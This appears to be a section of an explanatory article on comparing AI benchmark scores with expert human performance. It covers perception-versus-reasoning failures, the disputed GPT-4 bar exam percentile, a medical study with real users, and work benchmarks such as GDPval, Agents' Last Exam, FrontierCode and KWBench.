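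Some failures were systematic. When asked to name the later of two events, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. These results are for models from January 2025 or earlier, and the text scores on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the best models have since become much more reliable.

The two approaches have opposite strengths. Vendrow and colleagues didn't select for questions that models failed, so their error rates are closer to what users would see on similar ordinary questions. But they counted only one answer per question. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a model is fully reliable. Many models made no mistakes on 150 one-step arithmetic problems, but a model with a true error rate of 2% would do that about one time in 20. A question with a wrong answer key also stays in the set if every model gives that same wrong answer.

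### Perception or reasoning?

Longer reasoning won't fix most of the remaining failures if they come from misreading pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. The paper attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to reasoning.

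That split depends heavily on how the categories are defined. Latent inference failures include mistakes about a person's motive or a hidden quantity, which many people would call reasoning errors. They also include missing a decisive visual cue, which caused 21% of all failures and could equally count as a perception error. Reclassifying those failures would raise perception's share to 74%.

Changing what the models could do gives better evidence than labels do. Guo and colleagues ran some of them with software that let them inspect the pictures again, for example by zooming in. With this software, Claude Fable 5.1's score on 388 of the questions rose from 41.2% to 57.7%. Across four such combinations of model and software, failures fell from 944 to 759, mostly because the models identified objects, sizes and cues better. The number of mistakes about depth, where objects that overlap in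 the picture seem to line up in space, hardly changed (102 to 101). More reasoning had mixed effects. On questions about what had happened earlier, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 64% to 50% with one increase in reasoning effort, then rose to 56% with the next.

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, compared the effects of more image detail and more reasoning on the same questions. They tested two small open models, and the results for Qwen3-VL-8B show that the remedy depends on the task:

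| Task | Normal setting | More image detail | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects in large pictures | 59.2% | 82.7% | 58.1% |
| Geometry problems with a figure | 54.1% | 56.2% | 72.5% |
| Whether an object is present | 84.1% | 86.5% | 79.7% |
| Counting in altered pictures of familiar things | 4.2% | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Reasoning sometimes made the model less accurate about what was in the picture. For example, after an editor had removed a horse, the model inferred that the horse must be there because it had identified a mounted police officer.

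The altered pictures, such as an animal with an extra leg, revealed a third kind of failure. Ding and colleagues had the model draw a box around every leg or other part, then compared the boxes with its answer. In 69.3% of cases, both the boxes and the answer were wrong. In another 26.5%, the model boxed the right number but still answered incorrectly. It had apparently detected the extra leg but based its answer on the animal's usual anatomy. Showing the model its own boxes before the question raised its accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8% at the higher level of image detail.

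The researchers also replaced the altered pictures with written descriptions, and Qwen then answered every question correctly. The descriptions stated the count, so this result rules out little besides a problem with understanding the question. Geometry was a better test of reasoning. Given a written version of each problem, Qwen scored 49.5% without reasoning and 75.9% with it, so seeing the figure was not its main difficulty.

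*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) found a similar weakness in other open models. The models had to infer a visual concept from one picture that fits it and a few that don't. Even when given the correct features of every picture as text, ten of the 16 models scored only 0.46 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. Nearly all the models could apply a rule almost perfectly once they had it, so their difficulty was in finding the rule. The strongest Gemma 4 model was an exception, since it gained more from perfect perception than from perfect reasoning. Perception may become the main limit as models get better at reasoning, which would fit the leading models' results on *Humanity's First Exam*. However, one family of open models is weak evidence for a general trend.

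## Comparing exam scores with performance in expert work

Every check so far uses questions that include all the facts needed for an answer. Professionals often have to work with incomplete facts, for people who have their own interests, and they have no list of answers to choose from. The most direct check of an expert-level claim is to give a model a professional's task and compare its work with that of professionals. The result depends heavily on which professionals the tester chooses, as an early claim about GPT-4 shows.

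### The GPT-4 bar exam claim

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many American states use the exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half come from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, above the usual pass mark of 270, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

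The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it fits a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where 300 points was the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 test takers in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group:

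| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and spread from published averages and pass rates. On that curve, 62% of first-time test takers score below 298 and 31% score below the pass mark. The share of successful candidates that GPT-4 beat is therefore

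(0.62 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.45

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but its results section agrees with this calculation.

The estimate that GPT-4 ranks at the 15th percentile for writing is probably too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on writing, but some of those people pass because of strong multiple-choice answers. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank.

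The 140 points for writing are also uncertain. The researchers who ran the test didn't use the official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland, whose marks are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers later marked samples blind and gave them the same marks or higher. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed, since the essay score would have to be wildly wrong to eliminate its 28-point margin.

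The prompt also affected the score. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when the prompt included instructions and worked examples. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test takers on this half of the exam.

None of these percentiles is a rank among practising lawyers. Candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark, so their scores may understate what they could do. The exam also covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state. The writing column is the most relevant to legal work, and GPT-4's percentile was lowest there in every comparison. The same problem affects newer claims, such as those comparing a model's GPQA Diamond score with the 65% that experts scored on a different set of questions.

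### When the facts come from the user

A medical exam question describes the patient in one paragraph, even when the right option has been replaced with "none of the other answers". In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public have to describe the problem themselves. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. The study used ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

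When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Both the users and the models made mistakes in the conversations. Users left out important details and often ignored the model's correct suggestions. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models lacked the medical knowledge, but they do refute the claim that a model with this knowledge will give the public the help a doctor would. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do.

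The study tested models from 2024 that had no separate reasoning stage, and a newer model might ask better questions before answering. It also had no group that talked to a doctor, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a professional would have closed when relying on the same incomplete descriptions.

### Three ways to grade finished work

Some tests remove the user as a factor by giving the model a complete brief and grading its output. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, with the files needed to do them. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

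*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of tests of AI at work, lists two measures for GDPval, the win rate and the win-or-tie rate. The win-or-tie rate can mislead. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40% has a win-or-tie rate of 60%, even though the graders preferred the professional's work more often than the model's.

Random disagreement between graders also pulls scores toward 50%, which makes a weak model look closer to the experts and a strong one look less far ahead. GDPval experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. If there were no ties and each expert independently had the same chance of picking the worse version, that chance would be about 18%. A model whose work was better in 30% of cases would then appear to win 37%, and one whose work was better in 90% would appear to win only 76%.

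The newer results are harder to compare with human performance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. That variant ranks models against each other, so first place doesn't give a win rate against professionals.

A second way to grade work is to have a program compare it with an expert's finished version. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the University of California, Berkeley, draws its tasks from projects that more than 250 experts in 55 fields had already completed, often over days or weeks. An AI agent gets the input files, a virtual computer with the professional software, and up to five hours. The expert's version stays hidden in a separate folder until grading. In many tasks, output that fails an initial basic check scores zero, for example if a cutting tool's path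 would cause a collision.

In the June 2026 results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of the tasks. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of shorter tasks that an agent can do by typing commands.

Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard of 122 public tasks, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register. Part of the rise may come from changes to the set of tasks. With 122 tasks, the margin of error is about nine points, and only four tasks separate first place from fourth.

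GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI, and has helped to solve open problems in mathematics. Those results would not have led anyone to expect that it would complete fewer than half of these projects. However, the 42.6% figure counts only complete successes. With partial credit, its average score was 73.1%, so many of its failures were probably drafts that a professional could correct.

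The leaderboard doesn't include any people, so it's hard to say how far the models are from expert level. One expert completed each project, but a second expert might make different choices and fail the same automatic check. Because the test relies on these checks, it also excludes work whose quality a program can't measure, and experts do a lot of that work. For example, Sun, Han and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game.

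FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, uses a third method, in which a project's maintainers decide in advance what code they would accept. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source software wrote tasks from their own projects for the first version, spending over 40 hours on each task. A model's code must work, be well tested, follow the project's style and leave unrelated code alone. If it fails a "blocking" criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

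Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1. The harder test separates the models better:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
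| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 49.1% in November 2026. This doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of its changes. If its acceptable solutions earned 80% of the available points on average, about 61% of its solutions must have passed the blocking criteria. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says its experience with Devin shows that models still have trouble with unstated constraints. The drop in scores from version 1.1 to 2.0 fits that view, but larger tasks would lower scores anyway.

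### Noticing a problem that nobody mentions

An expert is sometimes most useful when the client has asked for the wrong thing. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice such mistakes without a hint. In one of its 223 tasks, a manager asks for a performance improvement plan, which sets goals for an employee whose work or conduct is unsatisfactory. The employee is a skilled engineer whose behaviour has led three colleagues to quit. The files also show, without comment, that he has sued a former employer for wrongful termination and that he alone looks after three critical systems.

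The official answer treats the plan as a document that may end up in court. The engineer must be able to meet every goal alone, because he could blame his colleagues if a shared goal were missed. The plan must also require him to document his systems. Every leading model instead wrote a conventional plan with shared and subjective goals, and scored zero.

Each task has five mandatory criteria, and missing one makes the whole score zero. An answer that meets all five gets

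score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g is the share of "good-to-have" criteria it meets and i is the share of "ideal" ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came first among 16 models, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1%. When they did so, their average scores were high, at 82.6% and 84.1%. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the optional criteria, so a user could easily have taken them for good work. Maloo reports that the same models explained the relevant concepts correctly when asked directly, which resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it.

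The all-or-nothing rule partly explains the low scores. A model that met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently, would meet all five on only 28% of the tasks. The rule also compounds errors by the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. If the judge wrongly rejected one satisfied criterion in 20, it would give zero to 23% of perfect answers. However, Maloo ran each model three times and reported only the best run, which raises the scores slightly.

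It is unclear whether an expert would pass. Practitioners confirmed that the scenarios were realistic, but the ranking includes only models. Maloo chose the final criteria, working from drafts by three AI models, and some of the criteria are debatable. For example, the engineer's plan fails if it includes feedback from colleagues, which some employment lawyers might allow.

Comparing types of task is more informative, because they are all scored by the same rule. Maloo gives pass rates of 67% for financial analysis and 64% for difficult judgement calls, but 25% for dealing with an adversary and zero for spotting badly designed incentives. These rates are far above any single model's overall result, so they apparently count a task as passed if any of the eight best models passed it. Even counted this way, the models failed most tasks that required working out what another person wanted or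 was hiding.

These models had all come out by spring 2026, but newer ones also struggle on a related test. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, and agents have to find issues the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. An attempt has to meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass, a standard some working accountants might also miss.

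### Separating the model from its tools

An agent may fail because of its harness, and *Agents' Last Exam* shows how large this effect can be. With the Codex harness, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks and its successor, GPT-5.5, completed 24.0%. With OpenClaw, they completed 20.5% and 21.1%. A tester who used only Codex would conclude that GPT-5.5 was more than three times as good at professional work, but with OpenClaw the two models performed almost equally.

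The failures of a single model in a single harness can suggest a cause. Sun, Han and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main weakness was a lack of specialist knowledge. However, about a third of the public tasks call mainly for software with a graphical interface, and agents often avoided it by writing their own scripts. An agent might do this because it doesn't know the profession's usual software, or because it has trouble using a mouse and reading the screen. Giving the agent the same functions as typed commands would help show which explanation is right.

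Repeated runs matter as much here as they do for simple questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and measured, among other things, whether an agent got the same result each time. They found reliability had improved much less than accuracy. An employer can reassign the tasks an agent always fails, but if the failures change from run to run, someone has to check all of its work.

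Most scores for professional tasks don't show which kind of failure an agent has. Sun, Han and colleagues ran some of their agents three times, and the average partial-credit score usually varied by one to three points. But an average can stay the same even if the agent succeeds at different tasks in each run. APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks across several applications, avoids this problem by reporting both pass@8 and pass^8, according to *Work Agents*.
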